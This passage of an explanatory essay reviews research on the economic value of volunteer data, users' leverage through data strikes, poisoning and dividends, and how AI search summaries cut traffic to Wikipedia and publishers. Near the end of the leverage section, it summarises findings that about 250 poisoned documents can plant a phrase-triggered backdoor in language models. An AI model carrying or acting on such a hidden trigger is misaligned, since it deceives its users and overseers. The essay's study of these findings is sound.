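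McMahon and his co-authors suspected that Google's boxes were keeping some of these visitors away. To test this, they recruited 224 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person used Google to look up seven things. Some saw the normal results, and others saw results with the Wikipedia-based boxes removed. On the four main tasks, people went to Wikipedia after 11.1% of searches with the boxes and 20.5% without them. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for variation between participants.

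The boxes also changed which site people credited. Asked where they had found their information, people named Google in 52% of answers when the boxes were present and 9% when the extension removed them. They named Wikipedia in 22% of answers with the boxes and 34% without.

McMahon and colleagues discussed a possible "death spiral", a phrase already used by people worried about Wikipedia. Fewer visitors would mean fewer editors and donations, so the articles would get worse, and so would the material that Google relied on. The researchers presented this as a risk, and their experiments were too short to detect it. Microsoft's "doom loop" document describes nearly the same sequence, with Microsoft in Google's place and publishers in the place of volunteers. The resemblance makes it somewhat more likely that Hecht wrote that document, but others had the idea too. Dario Taraborelli, then head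 of research at the foundation that runs Wikipedia, had described a similar "paradox of re-use" in 2015.

Google has since added AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries among its search results. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes a two-week field experiment on them that Agarwal and Sen ran in 2026 with 1,000 users. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a 38% fall in clicks on ordinary results from what is evidently the same experiment, and a separate estimate that the summaries cut traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. Crediting a source does little to make up for the lost traffic. In the browsing data behind *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), people clicked on a cited source in just 1% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview.

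### Presence: how often search engines show Wikipedia

The 2017 experiments covered only Google, and only on computers. Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *A Deeper Investigation of the Importance of Wikipedia Links*, added Bing and the privacy-focused DuckDuckGo. In February 2020 their software ran 432 searches on each, once as a desktop computer and once as an iPhone, and recorded where on the first page any link to Wikipedia appeared. These are the shares of desktop pages with at least one such link:

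| Type of search | Google | Bing | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most common searches | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| 282 trending searches | 67% | 72% | 68% |
| 50 medical searches | 16% | 26% | 54% |

Google and Bing both displayed special boxes for the medical searches, which may explain why Wikipedia appeared less often there.

A link's presence on a page is a weaker measure of value than clicks, because a link can appear without anyone wanting it. The most common searches included "facebook" and "youtube", and most people who type those are trying to reach the website, not to read about the company. The link's position also matters. For the common searches, Google showed a Wikipedia link on 86% of its iPhone pages, but users could see one without scrolling on only 2% of pages. On a desktop computer, they could see one without scrolling on 80% of pages, mostly because of the boxes in the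 right-hand column.

The choice of searches also affects the result. Vincent and Hecht point out that adding "Wikipedia" to every search would produce a rate of 100%. They chose common searches, but ran them all from one American city, and almost all were in English.

Hecht had been at Microsoft for about two years when this paper came out. It counted the company's search engine among those that rely on volunteers, and Microsoft lists the paper on its research website.

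Vincent and Hecht used milder language than appears in the unsealed documents. They wrote that one could see Wikipedia as a "subsidy" of free labor to search engines, and that the search companies' donations probably repaid only a tiny fraction of its value. They also noted that search engines send Wikipedia many of its readers, and described the companies' use of its content as legal.

So in 2021 Hecht thought that a company could profit from a lot of unpaid work without breaking the law. His move from "subsidy" to "theft" doesn't necessarily mean that he had changed his mind. Wikipedia's editors publish under a licence that lets anyone reuse their text, even commercially, if they credit the source, while most of the people whose work AI companies scrape haven't agreed to any such terms.

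### Revenue: what Wikipedia earns for other websites

Vincent, Johnson and Hecht (2018), in *Examining Wikipedia With a Broader Lens*, tried to estimate the dollar value of Wikipedia volunteers' work to Reddit, a discussion site whose users vote posts up or down, and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. For each site, they analysed about a million posts, plus about 40,000 more that linked to Wikipedia.

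Only 0.13% of Reddit posts and 1.28% of Stack Overflow posts linked to Wikipedia, but those posts did very well. On Reddit, their average score (upvotes minus downvotes) was 151, compared with 31 for other posts.

Some of that gap might have nothing to do with Wikipedia, because people who bother to add a link may also write better posts or have a larger following. The researchers therefore used a statistical model to estimate how likely each post was to contain a Wikipedia link, based on features such as its length, its timing and the writer's reputation. They then compared posts with and without links that had similar estimated likelihoods. This removes the influence of the features they measured, but not of anything they missed, such as how interesting the topic was.

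The answer also depends on what would have happened without Wikipedia, so they considered three possibilities for each Reddit post:

1. Nobody would have written the post. Wikipedia then gets credit for the whole score, 151 points.
2. The user would have written the same post with no link. Wikipedia gets credit for 141 points.
3. The user would have linked to some other website. Wikipedia gets credit for 108 points.

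For Stack Overflow, they could turn extra page views into money. They assumed that each view displayed two advertisements at $0.00466 each, the lowest price on the site's list, and that a quarter of users blocked advertisements. One view was therefore worth 2 × $0.00466 × 0.75, or about 0.7 cents. They estimated that Wikipedia links had brought Stack Overflow between 64 million and 234 million extra views over nine years:

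- 64 million views at 0.7 cents come to about $450,000, or $50,000 a year.
- 234 million views at 0.7 cents come to about $1.64 million, or $182,000 a year.

The published range is $49,700 to $180,900 a year. The small difference is mainly because the authors left out some views by experienced users, who see fewer advertisements.

Reddit did not publish page views, so the researchers used scores as a substitute and applied them to an estimated $19 million of advertising revenue. They estimated Wikipedia's contribution to Reddit in 2016 at $114,500 to $124,200.

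They concluded that Wikipedia may have been "(conservatively)" responsible for about $1.7 million across the two sites. That total matches the top of both ranges (nine years at $180,900 a year, plus $124,200), so it is not conservative in that respect. The bottom of the ranges adds up to about $560,000, a third as much.

Wikipedia got very little in return. In the week after a Reddit post linked to an article, it received about 0.4 more edits than in the week before, and neither site brought a detectable increase in new editors. Posts in "Today I Learned", a Reddit community for sharing surprising facts, raised the daily readership of the linked articles by about 13%, but the researchers found no reliable increase across Reddit as a whole. One likely reason is that 79 of the 100 Reddit posts they read closely already quoted or summarised the article, so users could get the interesting part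 without leaving Reddit.

These dollar figures date from when Reddit was a much smaller business. *WikiReddit* (2025), a dataset covering four years of Wikipedia links on Reddit, gives researchers better data for repeating the work. It still describes the way Reddit users share and act on these links as relatively underexplored.

*On the value of Wikipedia as a gateway to the web* (Piccardi et al., 2021) used a different method and got a much larger number. It estimated that other websites would have to pay $7 million to $13 million a month for search advertisements to get the clicks that English Wikipedia sends them for free. The number is larger partly because it covers clicks to every outside website, rather than the effect on two of them, and partly because it values the traffic at what it would cost to buy, which many of those websites would never have paid.

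### Wages: what it would cost to replace Reddit's moderators

Each of Reddit's thousands of communities has volunteer moderators who set its rules, remove harmful posts and ban people who misbehave. In *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work*, Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022) estimated what Reddit would have to pay for that work.

They began with moderators' private activity logs from 126 communities. The logs recorded when a moderator finished each action but not when the moderator started it, so they estimated how long each action took. If the previous action had ended no more than 60 seconds earlier, they counted the gap as working time. If the gap was longer, they used that moderator's median time for that kind of action.

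To extend their findings from this sample to the whole site, they used data from 378 active moderators to build a model that predicted working time from public information, such as how often a moderator posted comments with an official badge. They applied it to all 21,522 active moderators on Reddit and estimated a total of 466 hours a day in 2020, or about 78 seconds per moderator.

Over a year, 466 hours a day comes to 170,090 hours. At $20 an hour, those hours are worth $3.4 million, or 2.8% of Reddit's 2019 revenue of $120 million.

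The $20 is the median rate that American moderators advertised on UpWork, a marketplace for freelancers. Li and colleagues repeated the calculation with other rates:

| Hourly rate | Where the rate comes from | Value per year | Share of 2019 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | UpWork median, Philippines | $1.0 million | 0.8% |
| $7.25 | US federal minimum wage | $1.2 million | 1.0% |
| $10 | UpWork median, worldwide | $1.7 million | 1.4% |
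| $20 | UpWork median, United States | $3.4 million | 2.8% |
| $26 | UpWork mean, United States | $4.4 million | 3.7% |

The choice of wage affects the estimate more than the uncertainty about hours does. A check with a different statistical method gave between 359 and 611 hours a day, or $2.6 million to $4.5 million a year at $20 an hour. Raising the wage from $6 to $26 an hour more than quadruples the estimate.

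There is no neutral way to choose a wage. The $20 median comes from only 31 freelancers. American technology companies already employ many moderators in the Philippines, so $6 may be closer to what Reddit would pay. But it seems odd to value an American volunteer's work less because someone in the Philippines would do it for less. A replacement wage measures what the company saves, which is not necessarily what the volunteer deserves.

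Li and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound, mainly because the logs do not record the time moderators spend answering messages, discussing difficult cases or programming bots. The study also left out private communities.

Divided equally, $3.4 million comes to only about $158 a year for each active moderator. But in the sample, the busiest 10% of moderators did 68% of the work. At $20 an hour, someone who moderated for 40 minutes every day would have earned almost $4,900 a year.

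Replacement cost is also a poor measure of what Reddit would lose if the moderators stopped. A shop may pay a night guard $30,000 a year to protect stock worth millions. Li and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew how much advertising revenue moderators protect when they remove a harmful post.

Their estimate was still in use in 2026, when *The Gray Area*, a study of disagreements between Reddit moderators, gave $3.4 million as the minimum value of moderators' work and made the same comparison with Reddit's 2019 revenue.

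The paper's review of related research is closer to the subject of the unsealed documents than its calculations are. In it, Li and colleagues wrote in May 2022 that GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, depended on text from Wikipedia editors and Reddit users, and that GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, was built on code that people had published on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Hecht had therefore applied his argument about volunteers to AI models in print six months before ChatGPT came out, with one of Microsoft's own products as an example.

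### Why the figures cannot be added together

It would be convenient to add these results into one bill for unpaid work, but the four studies measure different things against different alternatives.

| Study | What "value" means | What the authors compared |
|---|---|---|
| McMahon and colleagues | Clicks on search results | The same search engine with Wikipedia hidden |
| Vincent and Hecht | Presence on results pages | Nothing (a count) |
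| Vincent, Johnson and Hecht | Votes, comments, page views and advertising revenue | Similar posts with no link, or with a link elsewhere |
| Li and colleagues | Wages the company avoids paying | Freelancers doing the same hours of work |

The two dollar figures can't be added together meaningfully, because Vincent, Johnson and Hecht estimated money that Reddit received, while Li and colleagues estimated money that it did not have to spend.

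Even two revenue estimates can overlap. Suppose a Reddit post earns $10 from advertising and would have earned nothing without the Wikipedia article it links to, the user who wrote the post, or the moderators who keep the community readable. Removing any one of the three loses the full $10, so this method credits each with $10. The total is $30, although Reddit received only $10. The same problem would affect any attempt to work out how much of an AI model's revenue is due to each of the millions of people whose writing went into it.

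The sums are also far too small to support the phrase "largest theft of labor in human history". The highest annual figure in the four studies is $4.4 million, for one job on one website. If Hecht based the phrase on a calculation, it must have covered far more people and work, perhaps by multiplying hours by a wage, as Li and colleagues did. Other researchers have since used that method to estimate the cost of writing a whole training set.

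## What did his research say people could do about it?

From 2019 to 2023, Hecht and his students also studied how people could use the value of their data to bargain with technology companies. The options they considered were withholding the data, spoiling it, giving it to a competitor and claiming a share of the profits. Their simulations mostly involved film recommenders and other small systems, and some of the results do not apply to a model like ChatGPT.

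### Data as labor

The group built on an argument from economics. Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues pointed out in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018) that technology companies usually treat data as capital that they create by observing willing people. If data is instead partly the product of those people's work, they have a claim to be paid for it. The economists expected resistance from "data monopsonists", companies with so few rival buyers that they can set the price of data at zero. They thought competition, regulation or a "data labor movement" could counter that resistance.

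According to the December 2017 draft of *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* by Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues, two of its five authors, Jaron Lanier and Glen Weyl, worked for Microsoft. Lanier, a computer scientist, had already proposed small payments for online contributions in a 2013 book. Weyl, an economist, and the law professor Eric Posner proposed "data unions" that would negotiate with technology companies on their members' behalf. Microsoft lists the paper on its research website, so the idea was public at the company before Hecht joined in 2019, though the listing doesn't mean that Microsoft agrees with the paper.

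Economists had left the term "data labor" vague. Hecht's group defined it in *The Dimensions of Data Labor* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) as "activities that produce digital records useful for capital generation". Hecht was the last of the paper's four authors. Under this definition, a person can do data labor without being paid or knowing it. The term covers both someone who labels images for a few cents each and someone who posts an article that a developer later uses for training.

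That is a very broad category. A phone that reports its location in traffic and a reporter who spends three months on an investigation both produce useful records, but few people would call both of them work. The paper therefore sorts data labor along six dimensions, which its authors turned into plain questions for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute:

- Legibility: do people know that a company is capturing their labor?
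- End-use awareness: do they know how the company uses the data?
- Collaboration requirement: does producing the data take more than one person?
- Openness: is the data open to the public?
- Replaceability: can the company easily replace the labor?
- Livelihood overlap: is the labor part of someone's occupation?

The answers affect how much power people have. Someone who doesn't know that a company is collecting their data can't decide to withhold it. Knowing that they are producing data isn't enough either, because people may knowingly write for the public without foreseeing how the text will be used. Data Ethics Club (2023), a reading group that discussed the paper, gave the example of Wikipedia editors who might not realise that they are helping to train language models.

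### Three kinds of pressure

In *Data Leverage*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2020) asked how people could influence a company that depends on their data. They defined data leverage as the power this dependence gives people. A group exerts it by harming the company's technology, helping a competitor's, or threatening to do either. Hecht, again the last author, had been at Microsoft for more than a year when the paper came out, and Microsoft lists *Data Leverage* (2021) on its research website too.

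In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data so that the company has less to train on. They don't necessarily have to stop using the service. For example, an Amazon customer could keep buying things but stop leaving reviews. People can withhold new data without anyone's permission, but deleting old data usually requires a privacy law that forces the company to comply. Even then, the company may keep a model trained on the deleted data, which Vincent and his co-authors called "data laundering". They noted one precedent for preventing this, a 2021 case in which the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete both its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

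Data poisoning means deliberately contributing misleading data so that the model learns the wrong things. A simple version is to play music you dislike so that a streaming service misjudges your taste. A small group can sometimes do a lot of damage this way, but the company will try to detect the bad data. If it finds and deletes that data, the poisoning has the same effect as a strike. Poisoning also involves deception, makes the service worse for other people and may break computer fraud laws.

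People can give their data to a competitor whose conduct they prefer, which the group called conscious data contribution. This is the easiest option to join because two companies can use the same data, so nobody has to leave the original service. The data can improve a small company's product, but that may not be enough if the company lacks money or potential customers find switching a nuisance.

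In Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike*, Hecht said the work was about "helping users have more power in this relationship".

### How much damage would a strike do?

In *Data Strikes* (2019), Vincent, Hecht and Sen simulated strikes against a film recommender, a system that predicts which films each user will like. They used two public datasets from the website MovieLens, one with a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users and another with about 20 times as many ratings.

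The researchers hid a fifth of the ratings at a time and tested whether the system could pick out each user's favourites from among the hidden films. If a user had given ten of those films four or five stars, the researchers counted how many of the ten appeared in the system's top ten. With everyone's data, the system found 77.4% of favourites in the smaller dataset. They then removed the ratings of randomly chosen users, retrained the system and measured again.

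When 30% of users went on strike, the score fell from 77.4% to 76.7%. When 30% boycotted the service entirely, it fell to 53.9%. Counting the departed users as zero would alone have lowered the score to 54.2% (70% of 77.4%), so the loss of their data accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the drop.

Hecht and his co-authors argued that 0.7 points matters more than it seems. A system that ranks films by their average rating, without knowing anything about the user, already scores about 76.0%. Personalisation therefore adds only 1.4 points, and the strike removed half of that. They cited evidence that personalised recommendations were worth $1 billion to Netflix. But the simulation can't show how much money a company would lose from a 0.7-point drop, because customers might not notice it.

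The strike was weaker against the larger dataset:

| Effect of a 30% strike | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Share of personalisation's benefit lost, all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Share lost by users who did not strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

In the larger dataset, the strike mostly worsened the strikers' own recommendations. They had deleted their ratings, so the system could no longer personalise their recommendations, while other users' recommendations barely changed.

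Data has diminishing returns, so a company with a huge dataset can lose a good deal of it before its product gets noticeably worse. A recommender learns a lot about which horror films go together from the first few hundred horror fans. After 10,000, the next fan mostly repeats patterns the system has already learned, and losing that fan's ratings does little harm.

Strikers can partly get around this by organising people with similar tastes. When half the women in the smaller dataset went on strike, the score for the remaining women fell by 0.38%, compared with 0.09% for everyone else. The effects of strikes by under-18s and by horror fans were even more concentrated. This could help a rival horror site win customers, but the people most affected are those who have most in common with the strikers.

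It is hard to know whether 30% of users would ever take part. *How Do People Change Their Technology Use in Protest?* reports two surveys of American web users, in which 30% of respondents in 2019 were protesting against at least one of five major technology companies. But they were not all protesting against the same company, and protest could mean using a product differently, which is much easier than deleting years of ratings.

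### How much would it help a competitor?

Diminishing returns weaken a strike but help a small competitor, because a company with almost no data gains the most from each new contributor. Vincent and Hecht (2021) tested this in *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?* by simulating a large company with a full dataset and a small one that received data from some of the large company's users.

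They measured how much of the gap the small company closed:

(small company's score − baseline) ÷ (large company's score − baseline)

The baseline is roughly the performance a company could get with hardly any data. In the paper's example, the baseline is 50% accuracy, the large company reaches 100% and the small one reaches 70%. The small company's gain over the baseline is 20 points, which is 40% of the large company's 50-point gain.

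The authors ran the simulation on four tasks, with between 1% and 50% of users or data going to the small company. This is how much it needed:

| Task | To close 50% of the gap | To close 80% | To close 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending Pinterest images | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Predicting film ratings | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Classifying images | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| Detecting abusive comments | 5% | 20% | 40% |

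The same figures show why strikes are weak. A company with 20% of Pinterest users' data is in the same position as a company that had all of it and lost 80%. So if four out of five users deleted their data, Pinterest's recommender would keep about 90% of its advantage over the baseline, at least for the users who remained. Adding a strike to the contribution helped little, closing at most another 5% of the gap when 30% of users took part.

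The results are less impressive than the table suggests. In the comment task, a company with 1% of the data already scored about 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so it had little room to improve. The recommenders also worked well only for people who had contributed data. Someone who joined the small company without bringing any got generic recommendations, however many others had donated theirs.

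### Would it work against a large language model?

Hecht and his co-authors saw early on that language models would be harder to influence. Vincent and Hecht wrote that GPT-3 might be too expensive ever to study with their method, which required retraining each model dozens of times.

A more basic difference is that a chatbot can answer your questions without having read anything you wrote, while a film recommender needs your ratings to serve you, so deleting them makes its recommendations to you worse. The effect on people who did not strike is therefore a better guide to a strike by writers. That effect was just 4.2% in the larger film dataset, and a language model's training set is far larger still.

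Vincent and colleagues thought that strikes or data poisoning on Wikipedia would probably do much more harm than good, because they would hurt readers everywhere as well as the companies. Helping a competitor doesn't work well either, because anyone can already copy Wikipedia, but few organisations can afford the computing power to train a model like GPT-3 on it. People who improve public sources may therefore help the richest companies most.

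A more recent paper, *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan et al., 2025), compared language models trained with and without pages from websites that had asked AI companies' crawlers to stay away. Leaving those pages out made almost no difference to the models' general knowledge, but leaving out major publishers reduced performance in specialised fields such as biomedical research. This resembles the film result, where strikes did the most damage within a narrow area of taste. The models were small by current standards, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the choice to withhold text was made by website owners, who are often not the people who wrote it.

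Poisoning seems to lose less of its effect as datasets grow. *Data Leverage* cited experiments in which attackers needed to corrupt up to 3% of a training set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 documents could plant a fault in models of very different sizes, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. But the fault they studied appeared only when a prompt contained a particular phrase. The models otherwise worked normally, so this is more of a security risk than a way for ordinary writers to win better terms.

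The group's research therefore suggests that individual writers have little chance of forcing an AI company to negotiate. A large publisher whose material is hard to replace has a better chance, especially if the AI company needs new articles every day.

### Paying people a share

A government could also require companies to pay, without anyone having to strike. In 2019 the governor of California proposed a "data dividend", a share of technology companies' profits for the people whose data they use. In *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019) examined how such a scheme might divide the money, but took no position on whether it should exist. The paper was a working draft that had not been peer reviewed.

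Anyone designing a dividend has to decide where the money comes from, who runs the scheme, which AI systems it covers, whether it pays for past data, whether it pays individuals or funds public projects, and how it values each person's contribution. The researchers concentrated on the last choice. They used ten datasets to estimate how much worse a model would become without each record, then tried several formulas for turning the estimates into payments.

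One dataset contained census records for about 36,000 people. If the total fund is $36,000, the average payment is $1, but the formula determines who gets it:

- If everyone receives the same amount, each person gets $1.
- If people whose records are more useful than the median receive double, half of them get about $1.33 and the other half about $0.67.
- With a more unequal formula, a small group gets $25 to $50 each, and most people get less than $1.

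Some formulas distributed the money about twice as unequally as American incomes, on a standard measure of inequality. One of them gave the median man in the census data 2.5 times as much as the median woman. People received different amounts because the records describing them affected the model to different degrees, not because they had done more or less work. In datasets of product reviews, by contrast, the money was split unequally mainly because a few people had written a large share of the reviews.

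The estimates were also unreliable for neural networks, the family of models that includes ChatGPT. The researchers checked them by removing records and retraining the models. The correlation between the estimated and actual effects was 0.93 for a simple statistical model, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.24 for a neural network. Paying everyone equally avoids this problem, but it gives the same amount to someone who wrote one review and someone who wrote a thousand.

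### How the papers' language compares with the internal documents

Several of Hecht's internal remarks have close counterparts in his published work. The table includes the "supply chain" document, which he probably wrote.

| Internal remark | Closest published idea |
|---|---|
| "theft of labor" | Data labor |
| "almost no one intended" their work for this purpose | End-use awareness |
| People are not "compensated for its use" | Data dividends |
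| AI could disrupt "the employment of the very people" behind the data | Livelihood overlap |
| Models lack ways of "distributing economic value down the supply chain" | Sharing data's revenue "more broadly" |

The internal documents call AI training "theft", a word Hecht and his co-authors did not use for companies' use of data in *Data Strikes*, *Data Leverage* or the draft on data dividends. Their harshest term was "data laundering", which they applied to models that remain after people delete their data, not to collecting the data. In 2019, Vincent and colleagues even called recommender systems "a highly cooperative project between the public and companies".

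The difference may come partly from the subject. People who rate films on a website have an account there and get recommendations in return, but a company that scrapes a stranger's blog has no such relationship with the writer. The group's language became sharper once generative AI arrived. In their introduction, Li and colleagues described artists and programmers who were angry at the "unapproved reuse" of their work and worried about their jobs. They presented the paper in June 2023, the same year that Hecht predicted inside Microsoft that millions of people would come to see an "astonishing theft". The complaint was much the same in both places, but Hecht had three co-authors on the paper and it went through peer review, either of which could have softened the wording.

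The published work describes companies' dependence on people's data as a way for the public to put pressure on them, while the internal "supply chain" and "doom loop" documents describe it as a danger to the company itself.

Hecht's former students have continued this research without him, and their later views are not evidence of his. Nicholas Vincent, the first author of most of these papers, was his doctoral student. In *Are We Horses?*, written without Hecht, Kim and Vincent describe scrolling and clicking as a "thin form of labor". They argue that the main question is whether companies use data on fair terms, not who owns it. Their complaint is about an unfair bargain, whereas an accusation of theft usually implies that the thing taken belonged to someone else.

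## Do AI products weaken the sources they depend on?

In the words of the document Hecht probably wrote, large language models can destroy their supply chain, but this can only happen if they cause their sources to produce less. The usual explanation is that people get answers from AI and stop visiting the websites that supplied the information. The "doom loop" also requires the models to get worse because their sources produce less.

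There is now good evidence that AI answers reduce visits to their sources. Activity has fallen steeply on programming forums, but the evidence from Reddit, Wikipedia and newsrooms is much weaker. The models have kept improving.

### Do people visit the sources less?

Microsoft's internal figures compared links in two of its own products, while outside researchers have mostly studied Google's AI Overviews. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. These adults clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to search pages with an AI summary and on 15% of visits to search pages without one.

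Some of that gap probably comes from differences in what people were searching for. Google produced a summary for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types "netflix" wants to reach a website, while someone who asks when the clocks change wants a fact and might not have clicked on anything even before AI summaries existed.

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) avoided this problem with a two-week experiment on 1,065 Americans, in which a browser extension hid Google's AI summaries from a randomly chosen group. On searches where Google produced a summary, people who could see it clicked 0.38 ordinary results per search and people who couldn't clicked 0.61, so the summaries cut clicks by about 38%. When Google produced no summary, the two groups clicked about equally often, as you'd expect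 if the summaries caused the difference.

People who saw summaries didn't search more often, so extra searches didn't make up for the clicks publishers lost. Hiding the summaries didn't make people less satisfied with their searches. In a later ProMarket article, Agarwal and Sen reported that clicks fell by 39.8%. All their participants used Chrome on a desktop computer, so the effect on phones could differ.

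The measured effect on Wikipedia is smaller. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* compared English articles with their German and French versions. Google made the summaries standard in the United States in May 2024, but did not do so in Germany or France that year. Over the rest of 2024, search visits to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to the other versions. This figure comes from the October 2026 version of the paper, and the 15% estimate for Wikipedia mentioned earlier is probably from an older draft. The effect on people who saw summaries must be larger than 5%, since only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed summaries for only some searches.

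The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has reported a larger fall. In May 2025 it noticed a surge of apparently human visitors from Brazil, who turned out to be bots, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. After improving its bot detection, the foundation found that human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. Marshall Miller of the foundation blamed "generative AI and social media" in a statement that FlowingData (2025) reproduces. Some accounts then left out social media, including the headline of 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* and a later summary by Pew Research Center.

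Google's summaries, as they worked in 2024, can explain only a small part of that 8%. The comparison with German and French articles implies about 100 million lost visits a month. Wikipedia gets more than 130 billion page views a year, or about 11 billion a month, so the loss is about 1%. But Google now shows summaries more often. They appeared on 18% of searches in Pew's 2025 sample and 42% in Agarwal and Sen's 2026 sample, although the two samples weren't directly comparable. Some people have also switched from search engines to chatbots, which neither study measured.

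Wikipedia's readership was failing to keep up with the growth of the internet well before ChatGPT. Christophe Henner, a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, calculates that page views across the foundation's projects fell by 9% between 2016 and 2025, while the number of internet users rose by 83%. In *Wikipedia at 25* (2026), an essay he wrote with help from an AI model, Henner argues that younger people prefer scrolling through short fragments to reading articles, and that AI sped up Wikipedia's decline but didn't start it.

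News publishers have lost visitors too. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites a survey by Digital Content Next, the publishers' trade association, in which the median member's visits from Google were 10% lower over eight weeks in mid-2025 than a year earlier. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that traffic to 30 large news sites started to fall in early 2023. Direct visits fell first, and search visits fell only after May 2024, when Google introduced its AI summaries. But Google also changed how it ranks pages in August 2024, so the timing alone can't show how much of the fall in search visits the summaries caused.

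### Do the sources then produce less?

Programming forums fit Hecht's description best. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, according to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026). The largest drops were in the most widely used programming languages.

On a related site for programmers who work with Ethereum, a blockchain, the number of questions fell by about 90%, from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). The typical wait for a first answer rose from 3.4 hours to 12.8. But the site's experts had started to leave before ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. Users with the highest reputation scores wrote 53.5% of accepted answers in 2020 and 10.9% in 2022. A loss of interest in Ethereum would also have reduced the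 number of questions.

The questions people no longer post on Stack Overflow may be the ones AI developers need least, because a model that has learned from thousands of questions about Python loops gains little from another one. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI model to grade a sample of the site's questions by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from about a third before ChatGPT to about 7% three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. Easy questions declined mainly in topics where the site already had plenty of material.

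These figures are shares, though, and a site's share of hard questions can grow while it receives fewer of them. With the share of advanced questions rising from 15% to 54%, their number would still fall if total questions dropped by more than about 72%, as they did on the Ethereum site.

By contrast, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) found no decline in advice-seeking on Reddit. Their paper, *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 communities where people ask for practical advice, such as legal or technical help, with 90 hobby communities, such as knitting, in the six months after ChatGPT's release and the same months a year earlier. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, and the researchers could rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%.

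They then repeated the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found apparent effects as large as those in published studies of its release. Communities were already growing and shrinking at different rates. For example, posts in communities for casual curiosity fell by 18% relative to the hobby groups after the release, but they had already been falling at about that rate. Some of Stack Overflow's 25% fall could also be an older trend. I still expect a real effect there, because chatbots are good at answering programming questions and users can test the answers immediately.

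Google's summaries may even help Reddit, one of the sites they cite most often. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a 2026 study by Zhang, Cui and Zhang, which found that the summaries raised the number of comments in affected communities by 12%.

If fewer people read Wikipedia, fewer may edit it or donate to it, much as Hecht and his co-authors suggested in 2017. The Wikimedia Foundation estimates in its draft 2026–27 plan that 1.5 billion people read the site each month and 273,000 edit it. If readership fell by 8% and the share of readers who edit stayed the same, Wikipedia would have about 22,000 fewer editors. The actual loss could be smaller, because people satisfied with a two-sentence summary are probably the least likely to start editing.

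Wikipedia's recruitment problem is also older than ChatGPT. Henner reports that new registrations fell by 36% between 2016 and 2025, while total edits rose by 37%. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) report in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* that edits to the English edition peaked around 2007. They found little evidence that AI had changed the long-term trends in discussion and governance, but they used article editing as their baseline, so they couldn't tell whether AI had reduced editing itself. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) found that articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost readers relative to other articles. Those articles may also have received fewer edits, but the evidence was inconclusive.

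Zhao and Berman found no sign that news publishers were cutting editorial jobs faster than other jobs. Advertisements for writers and editors fell more slowly than those for other staff, though publishers may still have hired fewer reporters if they cut hiring overall. The researchers also counted the pieces of page code that mark out articles, which fell by 31% relative to shopping sites. After they corrected for testing several measures at once, the p-value was 0.073, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance. Their study mostly covers the period before Google introduced its summaries, so it can't show how newsrooms responded to the larger losses since then. Newspapers had also been closing for many years before ChatGPT, as advertising moved online, so a count of recent closures wouldn't isolate the effect of AI.

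### How the loop could work at one newspaper

An invented local news site shows how lost clicks could turn into lost articles. Suppose that:

- it gets 5 million visits a month, half of them from Google;
- each visit is one page view and earns $20 per thousand in advertising, roughly the middle of the $9 to $31 range in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*;
- it spends all its revenue on articles, which cost $500 each;
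- Google shows a summary on 42% of the relevant searches and each summary cuts clicks by 38%, as in Agarwal and Sen's experiment.

If searches with and without summaries would otherwise produce equally many clicks, visits from Google fall by 0.42 × 0.38, or about 16%.

| Per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits from Google | 2.5 million | 2.1 million |
| Other visits | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
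| Advertising revenue | $100,000 | $92,000 |
| Articles funded | 200 | 184 |

So far this is a single loss of 8%. Whether it becomes a feedback loop depends on how many readers the 16 missing articles would have attracted.

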